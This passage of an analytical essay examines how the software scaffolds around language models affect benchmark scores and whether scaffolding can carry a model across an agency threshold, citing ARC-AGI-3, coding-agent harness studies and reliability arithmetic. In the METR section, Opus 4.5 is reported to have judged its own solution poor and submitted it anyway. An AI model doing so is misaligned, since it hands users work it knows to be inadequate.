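The virus analogy avoids one problem with Otto. A virus counts as a reproducer even though it could never reproduce alone, so something might count as an agent even though it could never act alone. However, copying serves the virus in a fairly clear sense, because its genes evolved through cells copying them. Fixing the tests serves the user who wrote the goal text, not the text itself. The definition also needs a limit, because otherwise a door handle could count as a scaffolded agent, with an open door as its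 goal and whoever turns it as its borrowed machinery.

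## Same model, different software: what the experiments show

Researchers can measure what a scaffold contributes without settling whether it is part of the agent. They keep the model's weights fixed, change the software around the model and compare the scores. Some of these experiments have found large differences, including one in which the same model scored 17.5% with one scaffold and 98.0% with another. Others have found that switching between well-known scaffolds changes the scores about as much as rerunning the same scaffold.

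### Games without instructions

The largest differences come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games made by the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. On every turn the player sees the grid and chooses one action, such as pressing one of five keys or clicking on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the objects are or how to win, so the player has to find out by acting. Later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

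The score for a level compares the number of actions the AI took, a, with a human baseline, h:

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed the level. Only actions in the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time between them. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25% and an AI that takes 100 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero.

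Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. An AI that matched the baseline on the first three levels and then got stuck would score (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%. If it took twice as many actions as the baseline on those three levels, it would score only 10%. The final score is the average over all games.

In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% under these rules on the 25 public games. ARC Prize tests leading models on a separate set of 55 unpublished games.

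### Two ways of carrying information forward

ARC Prize's Standard scaffold keeps a plain-text record of what the model saw and what it replied. The model also reasons privately before each reply, but the scaffold discards this reasoning after every action, so the model can carry an idea forward only by writing it in its reply, which the prompt invites it to do. When the record gets too long, the scaffold drops the oldest part.

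The Provider Adapter scaffold uses features the model's developer designed. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one call to the next and replaces older parts of a long conversation with a summary (compaction). Neither scaffold gives the model tools or hints about the games.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports how Astra did with each scaffold on the unpublished games. The "reasoning effort" setting controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

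| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

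Reasoning effort had little effect on the score when the scaffold preserved the reasoning, but a large effect when it did not. Runs without preserved reasoning also cost 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

Oddly, Astra did better in the Standard scaffold with no private reasoning than with a little. ARC Prize does not explain this. One possible explanation is that a model without private reasoning has to do its thinking in the visible reply, which the scaffold keeps.

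According to its testing policy, ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so differences of a point or two mean little. The gaps between the two scaffolds are much too large to be chance. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026), ten runs of one setup on 20 of the public games had a standard deviation of only about 4 points.

### Storage or skill?

OpenAI had already found the same effect with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official scaffold. When OpenAI preserved Sol's reasoning and turned on compaction, the model scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI stood to benefit from a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra support OpenAI's conclusion.

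OpenAI attributes the low score to Sol having to work out the game again on every turn, because it could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. On this account, the better scaffold preserved what Sol had already worked out but did not make it more skilled at the games. The software still contributed the storage, since the model itself keeps nothing between calls, but the model produced everything stored there.

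*When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tested when this kind of loss matters. Early in a short task, the model GPT-6 Luna saw a fact that it would later need to choose among ten options. One scaffold kept the whole history, while the other kept only recent turns. The model could look the fact up again in some tasks but not in others.

| History kept | Could look the fact up again | Could not |
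|---|---|---|
| All | 200 of 200 correct | 200 of 200 correct |
| Recent turns only | 200 of 200 correct | 15 of 200 correct |

Random guessing would give about 20 correct answers out of 200. A second model, Claude Haiku 5.5, showed the same pattern, except that it gave no answer when it had lost the fact. A short history therefore did not reduce accuracy as long as the model could recover what it needed. In ARC-AGI-3, a rule the player has worked out does not appear on the grid. The player can rediscover it by experimenting again, but this uses actions and lowers the score.

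Lencevicius then tested what caused the gap between ARC Prize's two scaffolds, which was 63 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games. Replacing the dropped turns with summaries, while still inviting the model to take notes, closed 86% of the gap. Summaries without the invitation closed 43%, and also preserving the model's private reasoning closed the rest. Notes and preserved reasoning therefore seem to serve much the same purpose, so having one makes the other less useful. The exact shares are unreliable because each comes from one run per game.

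Scores also depend on the model. The best score in the Standard scaffold was 0.5% when the games came out. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and Astra reached 62.7% in September. Before these gains, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and attributed failures to mistakes in the models' reasoning. For example, Opus 4.7 passed the first level of one game despite misunderstanding what clicking did, then failed the second level because it kept the same theory. Losing its earlier reasoning may have made the theory harder to correct, but this does not explain why the model formed it.

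### Programs, strategies and recorded moves

ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a scaffold that preserves information and also lets a model write and run programs. Astra wrote a new set of tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote maze_solver.py to find routes, then added combat_solver.py for fighting and patrol_solver.py for moving guards. A fourth program, sync_state.py, compared its predictions with what happened in the game.

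ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers had no such help. Even without the programs, Astra scored 99.9%. In those runs, it wrote its plans in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step identifies a coloured part of the game.

People can also put their own strategies into a scaffold. Before the games came out, ARC Prize hired researchers to build scaffolds using three of the games, then tested those scaffolds on the whole public set. In a variant of the game TR87, the model Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a custom scaffold and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. In another game, BP35, it scored 0% with and without the scaffold.

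The TR87 result shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and send valid actions, so its earlier failure had another cause. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes from the contrast that custom scaffolds are a poor measure of general intelligence, because their strategies do not carry over to new games. BP35 may also have required something Opus 4.6 could not do with any scaffold, and the two scores fit both explanations.

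In the extreme case, the software contains the whole solution. ARC Prize published a scaffold that scores 100% on every public game by replaying moves people had made. This is why its official ranking excludes scaffolds designed for the games.

Some scaffolds fall between these extremes and help the model build its own account of a game. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes one in which agents save what they learn and write programs that simulate the game. Sol scored 85.1% on the public games with this scaffold, compared with 38.3% with preserved reasoning and compaction. GPT-5.5 scored 50.2% on the public games with this scaffold, whereas it had scored 0.43% on the unpublished games with the Standard scaffold. Replacing the new scaffold's memory system with ordinary text files lowered GPT-5.5's score by about 12 points, to 38.4%.

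### Models that build their own scaffolds

Lehmann and Vahdati asked whether models could write a good scaffold without human help. Each model built software for playing ARC-AGI-3, tried it on five games and revised it twice. The researchers repeated this 27 times across different models and effort settings and tested every version on 20 other games.

Scores ranged from zero to nearly perfect. Astra scored between 92.6% and 97.6% with its scaffolds. Opus 5 averaged about 40% with scaffolds it had built, although it has scored 100% on the public games with scaffolds that people helped to design. The two revisions raised the average score by 8.4 points on the games the models had practised on but by only 2.8 points on the others, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

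Discarding information can lower scores. When one of Sol's revisions replaced a chain of connected calls with separate calls and a limited memory, the score fell from 44% to 22%, and the cost fell from $31 to $7 per game.

The researchers also swapped some scaffolds between models, and the results show that either a weak model or a weak scaffold can keep the whole system from succeeding. Two other models, Terra and Luna, did not score higher with scaffolds that Sol had built, so their own play was holding them back. Sol scored close to zero with scaffolds that a Sonnet model had built, so the scaffolds were the obstacle.

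*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports clearer benefits on ARC-AGI-3 from scaffolds that revise themselves. Some of these scaffolds changed only their memory, while others could also change their tools and skills.

### The Binding Constraint Thesis

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, May 2026) proposes the Binding Constraint Thesis, which holds that on long tasks, when the models are of similar strength, the scaffold often affects the score at least as much as the choice of model does.

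They compare the scaffold to the controller in a feedback system. A model cannot correct a failed action unless the scaffold returns information about the failure. They infer that a better model makes fewer errors but does not respond better to the errors it makes. This inference is doubtful, since a model also has to interpret an error message before it can act on it.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues collected cases in which the same model got very different scores. The table shows some of the largest differences. Most of the tests involve repairing software or working in a computer terminal.

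| Model | Test | Change of scaffold | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | Shared test scaffold to Claude Code | 45.9% to 55.4% |
| Grok 4 | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-agent to its developer's own scaffold | 58.6% to 72–75% |
| GPT-5.4 | Terminal-Bench 2 | Automatic improvement of the scaffold | 69.7% to 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified Mini | SWE-agent to a general-purpose scaffold | 68% to 34% |
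| GPT-5 | SWE-bench Verified Mini | SWE-agent to a general-purpose scaffold | 46% to 12% |
| Not named | Tasks at the company Vercel | 15 tools to 2 tools | 80% to 100% |

In the first case, six leading models differed by only 4.9 points when they all used the shared scaffold, so changing the scaffold made more difference than choosing among those models. The Vercel case shows that removing parts can improve a scaffold. But these comparisons usually involved many changes at once, and different teams built the scaffolds, so they do not show which change mattered.

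The researchers therefore ran their own experiment on 100 software repairs, with two runs for each combination. The minimal scaffold did not retry failed tool calls, check results or shorten long conversations. The improved scaffold retried failed calls and shortened conversations, and the full scaffold also checked results and could return to an earlier state. The table gives the percentage of repairs that succeeded.

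| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) across scaffolds for one model averaged 18.48, which is 7.8 times the average variance across models in one scaffold, 2.37.

They also give a formula that divides the total variance into three parts:

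total = models + scaffolds + pairing

The last part is high when a scaffold suits some models better than others. For the nine scores in the table, the formula gives:

19.04 = 0.56 + 16.67 + 1.81

The scaffolds account for 88% of the variance and the models for 3%.

These shares depend heavily on what the researchers chose to compare. They picked three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard and three scaffolds that ranged from bare to elaborate, which made a large ratio likely. The ratio therefore cannot show how much scaffolds matter in general. The researchers do not claim that it is universal, and their thesis covers only models of similar strength.

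Two models swapped rank in six of nine comparisons between scaffolds. If the models were equally good, chance would produce 4.5 swaps on average, so six is weak evidence that particular models suit particular scaffolds. The formula also has no term for variation between repeated runs. *MedicalHarness* (2026) adds one in its study of medical tasks, which keeps some of that variation from being mistaken for an effect of pairing a particular model with a particular scaffold.

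*Model or Scaffold?* (2026) found almost the opposite with 10 models and 10 scaffolds. It attributes 81% of the variance in coding agents' ability to the model, 14% to the scaffold and 5% to the pairing. The estimates are rough, ranging from 54% to 93% for the model's share and from 2% to 39% for the scaffold's. Only 2 of 15 comparisons reversed the order of two models. These results count against the general claim that scaffolds matter more than models, but less clearly against the same claim about models of similar strength.

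### Swapping the scaffold and running it again

A difference between two scaffolds means little unless it is larger than the difference between two runs of the same scaffold. To compare these differences, Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent in an October 2026 experiment, and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed.

On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, the same share as repeating a run. Changing the model changed the outcome of 26%. None of the three scaffolds was consistently best. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of the tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode.

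When the researchers repeated the experiment with two models, scaffolds did not consistently win the same tasks again, as they would be expected to if each had particular strengths. Among the tasks on which two scaffolds' results differed in both runs, the same scaffold won five both times, and the winner changed on seven. When the researchers compared the two models instead, the same model won 10 of 15 such tasks both times.

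The researchers also ran four of the models on 445 easier tasks, where eight of the twelve differences between scaffolds were very probably smaller than 5 points. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average, even though mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single tool and Claude Code sends about 20 times as many tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call.

The largest exception on these tasks was with Qwen3.8-27B, where OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points, probably for a technical reason. The model's responses sometimes hit a length limit. Claude Code then prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not, and 34 of its attempts ended this way. All but one failed. When the researchers raised the limit and repeated the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. The improvement fits this explanation but is not large enough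 to rule out chance.

Scaffolds affected cost more clearly. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much per task as OpenCode, with no detectable gain in success.

These results show that switching between established scaffolds often makes little difference in absolute terms, even on long coding tasks. They do not strictly refute the Binding Constraint Thesis, because the seven models differed widely in strength. On the hardest tasks, the weakest model solved about a quarter and the strongest more than 80%.

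### METR's comparison

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had reached a similar conclusion in February 2026. It measured agents' time horizons. An agent's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the agent completes about half the time. METR normally uses two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. Triframe has the model suggest several actions and rate them, then carries out the best. Critics suspected that the models would do better with Claude Code and Codex, which companies had developed for their own models.

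METR tested this by resampling its results many times and counting how often each scaffold came out ahead. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. The second result favours Triframe, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The specialised scaffolds also caused some odd failures. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, although no user was there to accept. At the fourth step of its plan, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once identified its solution as poor, then submitted it anyway. Both scaffolds normally have a person who can step in, so a fully automatic test may put them at a disadvantage.

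METR gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens to check whether the token budget had limited Claude Code, and the result barely changed. METR did not test OpenAI's coding-specific version of GPT-5, which might have used Codex better. The differences between the scaffolds were not statistically significant, but the scaffolds could still differ somewhat.

### Components that get in each other's way

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested the common assumption among builders that adding components to an agent can only help. Liu used five components: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection on each step. Liu ran the model Llama-3.1-8B with each of the 32 possible combinations, or scaffolds, on two kinds of question.

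The first kind of task required facts from several encyclopaedia articles. Over ten repetitions, an agent with only tools scored 0.233 on a scale from 0 to 1, while an agent with all five components scored 0.177. The second kind was school mathematics. An agent with tools, structured reasoning and reflection did best, getting 43% of the answers right, compared with 24% for an agent with all five components.

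The paper measured each component's contribution with the Shapley value, which averages the effect of adding a component over all combinations of the other components. The table gives the results for the encyclopaedia questions.

| Component | Average contribution |
|---|---|
| Tools | +0.177 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 |
| Reflection | +0.004 |
| Memory | −0.016 |
| Planning | −0.029 |

Averages can hide how components interact. Adding structured reasoning lowered the score of an agent that had only tools, but raised the score of one that also had planning and reflection. Builders who add one component at a time and stop when the score falls may therefore miss the best combination.

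The interference seems to fade in stronger models. Adding reflection to tools raised Llama-3.1-70B's score from 0.369 to 0.441, whereas it had lowered the smaller model's score. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.396 with one component and 0.398 with all five.

These findings have a narrow scope. The models are old and mostly small, and each run allowed at most four steps, so planning and memory had little chance to help. "Planning" and "memory" were also just instructions in the prompt. No program enforced a plan, and the agent had no memory store outside the context window. The estimated benefit of tools is probably too high, because only the tool instructions explained how to submit an answer. Without them, the average score on the encyclopaedia questions was 0.043.

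### Why some changes matter so much

Most of these results make sense if scaffolds matter a lot when they lack a function the task needs, or connect it badly, and matter little once those functions work. An agent that cannot submit its answer will fail however good its model is. The Standard scaffold did not keep the reasoning that ARC-AGI-3 depends on. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent both let a model read files, change them and run tests, and a strong model can make good use of either.

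Faulty connections between components can lower scores as much as missing functions. Liu and Han cite a study of five scaffolds in which one scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter, the code that connects it to the test, and 73.4% with a full one. Much of SWE-Lego's 44-point loss in OpenCode came from mismatched tool-call formats. Fixing such a fault greatly raises the score without improving the model or the scaffold's methods.

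In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these problems from ordinary failures. They collected 52,168 runs and recorded whether the agent finished properly and whether it solved the task. The scaffold with the best record of finishing properly did not always solve the most tasks, and the ranking changed with the model and the test. A smooth connection between model and scaffold is therefore useful, but it does not guarantee that the agent will solve the task.

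Models also differ in which functions they need software to supply. Newer versions of Claude work without the to-do list that earlier versions needed. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that developers will keep building good ideas from scaffolds into their models, or into the services they provide with them. Its example is step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1 model. Differences in performance between scaffolds may shrink on tasks like today's and reappear on harder ones.

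This explanation can easily become circular, because after any large gain someone can say that the old scaffold must have lacked a function. Lencevicius avoided this by predicting beforehand that a short history would do harm only when the model could not recover the lost fact. Most of the other studies include no such prediction.

### Results that fit less well

*DeltaScience* (2026), a test on real scientific problems, is the clearest exception. Switching the model HY4 from one working scaffold, CodeBuddy, to another, DSH, raised its score by 11.0 points. Changing the model within a scaffold changed the score by only 5.1 to 6.0 points. DSH still led by 8.6 points when the researchers excluded runs that failed because they ran out of time. CodeBuddy may have lacked something that science requires, but the comparison doesn't show what.

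Sol's results on ARC-AGI-3 are also hard to interpret. Preserved reasoning and compaction had already fixed the obvious fault, yet NVIDIA's scaffold raised the score by another 47 points. The ability to write and test a simulation of the game could count as a missing function, although the games do not strictly require it, since Astra scored 99.9% without being given a way to run programs.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues' results are also hard to reconcile with Liu and Han's, though both experiments used tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In the first, replacing a minimal scaffold with a full one raised scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while in the second, mini-SWE-agent did about as well as Claude Code. One possible reason is that the first experiment allowed only 50 steps per task and the second 300, which would give an agent more chances to recover from mistakes. The models and scaffolds also differed,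 and nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

The kind of task may matter too. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently the same models ranked under different scaffolds, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, although both estimates are imprecise. The paper also found that a scaffold can change which tasks an agent solves without raising its overall score.

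Some apparent exceptions may be noise. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by as much as 0.267 on a customer service test. The test had only 15 tasks, so this is a difference of four tasks, and the paper estimates that chance variation in a single run could account for about two.

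## Can a scaffold carry a fixed model across an agency threshold?

Changing the scaffold greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 but often made little difference to how well models repaired code. Neither result alone shows that a system became an agent. If the threshold is a set of conditions that define agency, we have to check which of them a scaffold can meet. For a threshold based on capability, we have to work out how the scaffold's parts combine with the model's own reliability.

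### Conditions a scaffold can meet

Many philosophical definitions of agency take human beings as the standard, which excludes software and most animals. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) propose a threshold that requires neither life nor consciousness. In their account, what an agent does depends on its accessible history (what it has learned and done as an individual), its adaptive repertoire (the ways it can act, which it can extend) and its environment. Its actions in turn change all three. An agent must also form new goals while pursuing its original ones. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns from others to crack food open with a stone may then try to crack open any object it finds.

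They conclude that the Smallville characters meet these conditions inside their simulated town. Each character's memory stream is its history, and characters who accepted an invitation to the Valentine's Day party changed their plans for the day, which counts as forming new goals. Coscientist, a 2023 system that used GPT-4 to plan and run chemistry experiments in a real laboratory, does not meet the conditions. It had only four modules, which searched the web, read documentation, ran code and controlled equipment, and its software reset the prompt after each experiment, so it kept no history.

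Both shortcomings were in Coscientist's scaffold. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil suggest giving such a system a memory like the Smallville characters' and letting it adapt its modules or write new ones, none of which requires new weights. Current coding agents come close to this, since they can keep files between sessions and write programs to use as tools. The case is weakest on the condition about goals. Accepting an invitation is a modest way to form a goal, and Butlin's objection that the characters never reconsider their original goals still applies.

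*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) requires five elements for agency, each at least partly present, and judges them by their role in organising behaviour. A system could have a model, memory, tools and a planner and still not be an agent if, for example, its stored facts never affected its actions when those facts were relevant.

The table shows what the scaffold does and what the model does. The first four rows are van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's conditions, and the other five are Ferreira's.

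| Condition | What the scaffold can do | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Accessible history | Store records and retrieve them | Use the records |
| Adaptive repertoire | Run tools and save new ones | Write new tools or use old ones in new ways |
| Environment | Connect the model to files, websites or instruments | Request suitable actions |
| New goals | Store them and include them in later prompts | Propose them |
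| Standing intent | Keep the goal text between calls | Follow it |
| Situated perception | Return messages and tool results | Interpret them |
| Appraisal of what matters | Prompt for an appraisal | Produce a sensible one |
| Selection within constraints | Block forbidden actions | Choose among the rest |
| Feedback and revision | Report what an action did | Revise the plan |

The scaffold contributes to every row, and no row requires a change of weights. By these definitions, changing the software around a model can be enough to produce an agent, provided the model already has the necessary abilities. A model that could not interpret a test report would fail the feedback condition even if the scaffold delivered the report accurately.

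Ferreira treats the ability to decide whether to act at all as going beyond this minimum. Most current agents start work because of a request or a scheduled event. Suppose a scaffold runs the model every ten minutes to check whether anything needs attention. Ferreira would count any resulting action as self-initiated, because the timer prompts only an appraisal. If the timer triggered the action directly, as a thermostat's threshold does, the action would not count. A scaffold can therefore prompt a decision, but the decision has to come from the model's output.

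Other definitions lead to different conclusions. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil exclude single-celled organisms, because their reactions seem to depend on what kind of organism they are and not on individual experience. Barandiaran and Almendros use a bacterium as their example of an agent and exclude language models. A scaffolded model might therefore count as an agent under the first definition but not the second, while a bacterium counts only under the second. No experiment with scaffolds can decide between these definitions, because they are based on different views of what matters in agency.

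### Where the boundary goes

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of agency depends on a reference frame, their term for a set of choices the observer makes first. The observer has to choose where the system ends, which variables to use in tracing the cause of an action, what makes a goal meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. If setting a room to 20 degrees counts as a goal, then even a broken thermostat that always does this has one.

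Whether a language-model agent crosses an agency threshold depends largely on what is counted as part of the agent. The model alone doesn't adapt from one call to the next, but a system that also includes the loop and the memory store can change its response to a request with experience. Adding a memory store can therefore take the wider system, though not the model, across the threshold.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which may go too far. They also mention choosing the frame that best predicts or explains behaviour. By that standard, the wider boundary is usually better for a coding agent, because nobody could predict its next edit without knowing what the scaffold had put in the prompt. The narrower boundary is better for other purposes, such as finding out whether a weakness will appear in every product that uses the model.

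*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises a problem for any account that lets an observer set a system's boundary. If a system needs an outside agent to separate it from its surroundings, that agent needs another, and so on. Abel and colleagues could reply that they are discussing how to measure agency, not what causes it. Still, the objection points to a real difference, since a crow's body maintains its own boundary whether or not anyone measures it, while engineers decide which files and programs belong to a software agent.

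### Required and compensating components

Whether a new component produces a jump in capability depends on how it combines with the others. Suppose a repair requires an agent to read a file, edit it and run a test, and each step independently works 90% of the time. The repair then succeeds 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), but it always fails if the agent lacks any of the three functions. An engineer who adds them one at a time will see no improvement until the third, which raises the success rate from 0 to 73%.

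Suppose an agent can try to recover a fact from its notes, from its preserved reasoning or by searching. Each method works half the time, independently of the others, and any one is enough. The agent succeeds 50% of the time with one method, 75% with two and 87.5% with three, so each added method helps less than the one before.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes scaffolds that expand the actions a model can take from scaffolds meant to improve its performance, such as memory and planning modules. The first kind is more likely to cause a jump, because a missing action is more likely to be a required component.

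Liu's experiment with 32 combinations of components fits this. On the encyclopaedia questions, every combination with tools (0.142 to 0.284) outscored every combination without them (0.000 to 0.099). Tools were nearly required, though partly because of the instructions they came with about submitting answers. A formula that adds a fixed amount for each component accounts for 92% of the variation in these scores, but much of that is probably the effect of tools.

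Some scaffold components are useful only together. *Verify–Backtrack Loop* (2026) describes a scaffold that checks whether the conditions for an action hold and diagnoses the failure if they do not, so that the agent can return to an earlier goal. The scaffold raised success by up to 22 points over ReAct. With only one of the two components, the agent did worse than plain ReAct in several settings, so testing them separately could hide their combined benefit.

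A missing component can be hard to notice in a single reply. *Classic AI Scaffolding for LLM Social Agents* (2026) removed software that guided agents through social scenes such as a restaurant visit. The agents still talked fluently and sometimes negotiated more directly than before. But in all six runs of each of two reduced versions, they left out major parts of the scene, such as checking in or ending the visit. The model probably knew how restaurant visits go, but it no longer had the software that kept that knowledge in use.

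### A task of 100 steps

A threshold can also appear when no component is strictly required, because small risks accumulate over a long task. Suppose a task has 100 steps, any uncorrected error ruins it, and errors are independent of one another. If the model gets a step wrong with probability e, and a loop in the scaffold repairs a share c of its errors, the chance of success is:

[1 − e(1 − c)]¹⁰⁰

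A model that is 98% reliable at each step completes a 100-step task 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, of the time if no errors are repaired. If the scaffold's loop repairs 80% of errors, the error rate per step falls from 0.02 to 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004, and the success rate rises to 0.996¹⁰⁰, or 67%. If being able to do the task means succeeding at least half the time, the loop has carried the system across the threshold.

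The same loop does little for a model that is 80% reliable at each step. It reduces the error rate per step from 0.2 to 0.04, so the model would complete a 100-step task only about 2% of the time (0.96¹⁰⁰). The table shows how success depends on the model and the loop together.

| Errors repaired | Success with a 98% reliable model | Success with an 80% reliable model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | Below 0.001% |
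| 18.74% | 19% | Below 0.001% |
| 80% | 67% | 2% |
| 95% | 90% | 37% |

To succeed half the time, a system must keep its error rate at or below about 0.7% per step. The stronger model reaches this if the loop repairs about 66% of its errors, and the weaker model only if the loop repairs about 97%. The loop's contribution depends on the model, so no single figure describes it in general. Repairing 80% of errors adds 54 points to the stronger model's success rate but only 2 points to the weaker model's. The curve is steep but has no sudden break, and the threshold depends on how often a user needs the agent to succeed.

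### Are the assumptions realistic?

Repairing 80% of errors is a generous assumption for an agent that checks its own work. *ReflectPO* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small model, on tasks with several rounds of tool use, and had another model judge which steps contained errors and whether the agent later recovered. Qwen3-8B recovered from 18.74% of its errors. At that rate, the stronger model in the example would succeed 19% of the time, hardly better than with no repairs.

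A more accurate model can correct a smaller share of its errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) cites a comparison of three models in which GPT-3.5, which was 66% accurate, corrected 26.8% of its errors. The strongest model, which was 94% accurate, corrected only 16.7%, perhaps because its errors were harder. After correction, it was still far more accurate than GPT-3.5, at about 95% against 75%.

According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), the main difficulty on long tasks is that agents fail to detect their first error, and an outside signal can enable them to recover. Software tests provide such a signal for a coding agent. A scaffold may therefore help a model repair a much larger share of its errors when a program can check the work than when the model has to judge it.

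The assumption of a constant risk of failure at every step is also uncertain. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that such a risk could explain how agents' success falls as tasks get longer. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long. In 2026, Ord concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on.

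However, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that comparing success on tasks of different lengths cannot settle this, because the tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks have a 1% risk of failure per step and half have a 5% risk. The average risk falls from 3% at the first step to about 1.1% after 100 steps, even though the risk within each task stays constant, because nearly all the runs that have not failed by then are on the easier tasks.

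Errors also aren't always independent. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude annotate 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering questions. In 74, the agents kept reusing a mistaken belief or other faulty information. In 68, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven of those runs. They responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again, but never completely removed the error.

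In 56 runs, restoring an earlier state of the agent would also have restored the faulty plan, instructions or stopping rule, which may help explain why merely trying again can fail. These figures do not measure how often repairs work, because the sample excluded successful runs.

### Voting on a million steps

A scaffold can also reduce errors without relying on a model to find its own mistakes. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models working alone began to fail at around six disks.

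The scaffold made separate calls for each move. Each prompt contained only the general strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model gave the next move and the resulting position. The scaffold discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and kept asking until one answer had come up three more times than any other. With GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now old model, the system made every move correctly.

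If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the chance that it gets k votes ahead first is:

1 / (1 + [(1 − p) / p]ᵏ)

In the 100-step example, requiring a lead of three votes would raise the 98% reliable model's success rate to 99.9% and the 80% reliable model's to 21%. A lead of six would raise the weaker model's rate to 98%, so a different scaffold can make a model reliable on the whole task when the repair loop could not.

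Voting does not help every model, however. If there are only two possible answers and p is below 50%, a larger required lead makes the result worse. With a required lead of three, a model that is right 40% of the time would choose correctly only 23% of the time. When there are several wrong answers, p can be below 50%, but the right answer must still be more common than each wrong one.

The method also relies on errors being largely independent, because voting can't correct a mistake the model makes every time. The scaffold carried a fixed model across a threshold of reliable execution, but people supplied most of the foresight, since the prompt contained the strategy and the researchers had already divided the task into single moves.

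### Writing and chimpanzees that learned numerals

Surroundings have sometimes raised the abilities of people and other animals with little change in the brain, so animals may be a useful guide to what a scaffold can do. There are differences, though. An animal's memory, planning and motives change together and slowly, and its foresight seems to be a matter of degree, while a user can swap, copy or delete a scaffold in minutes.

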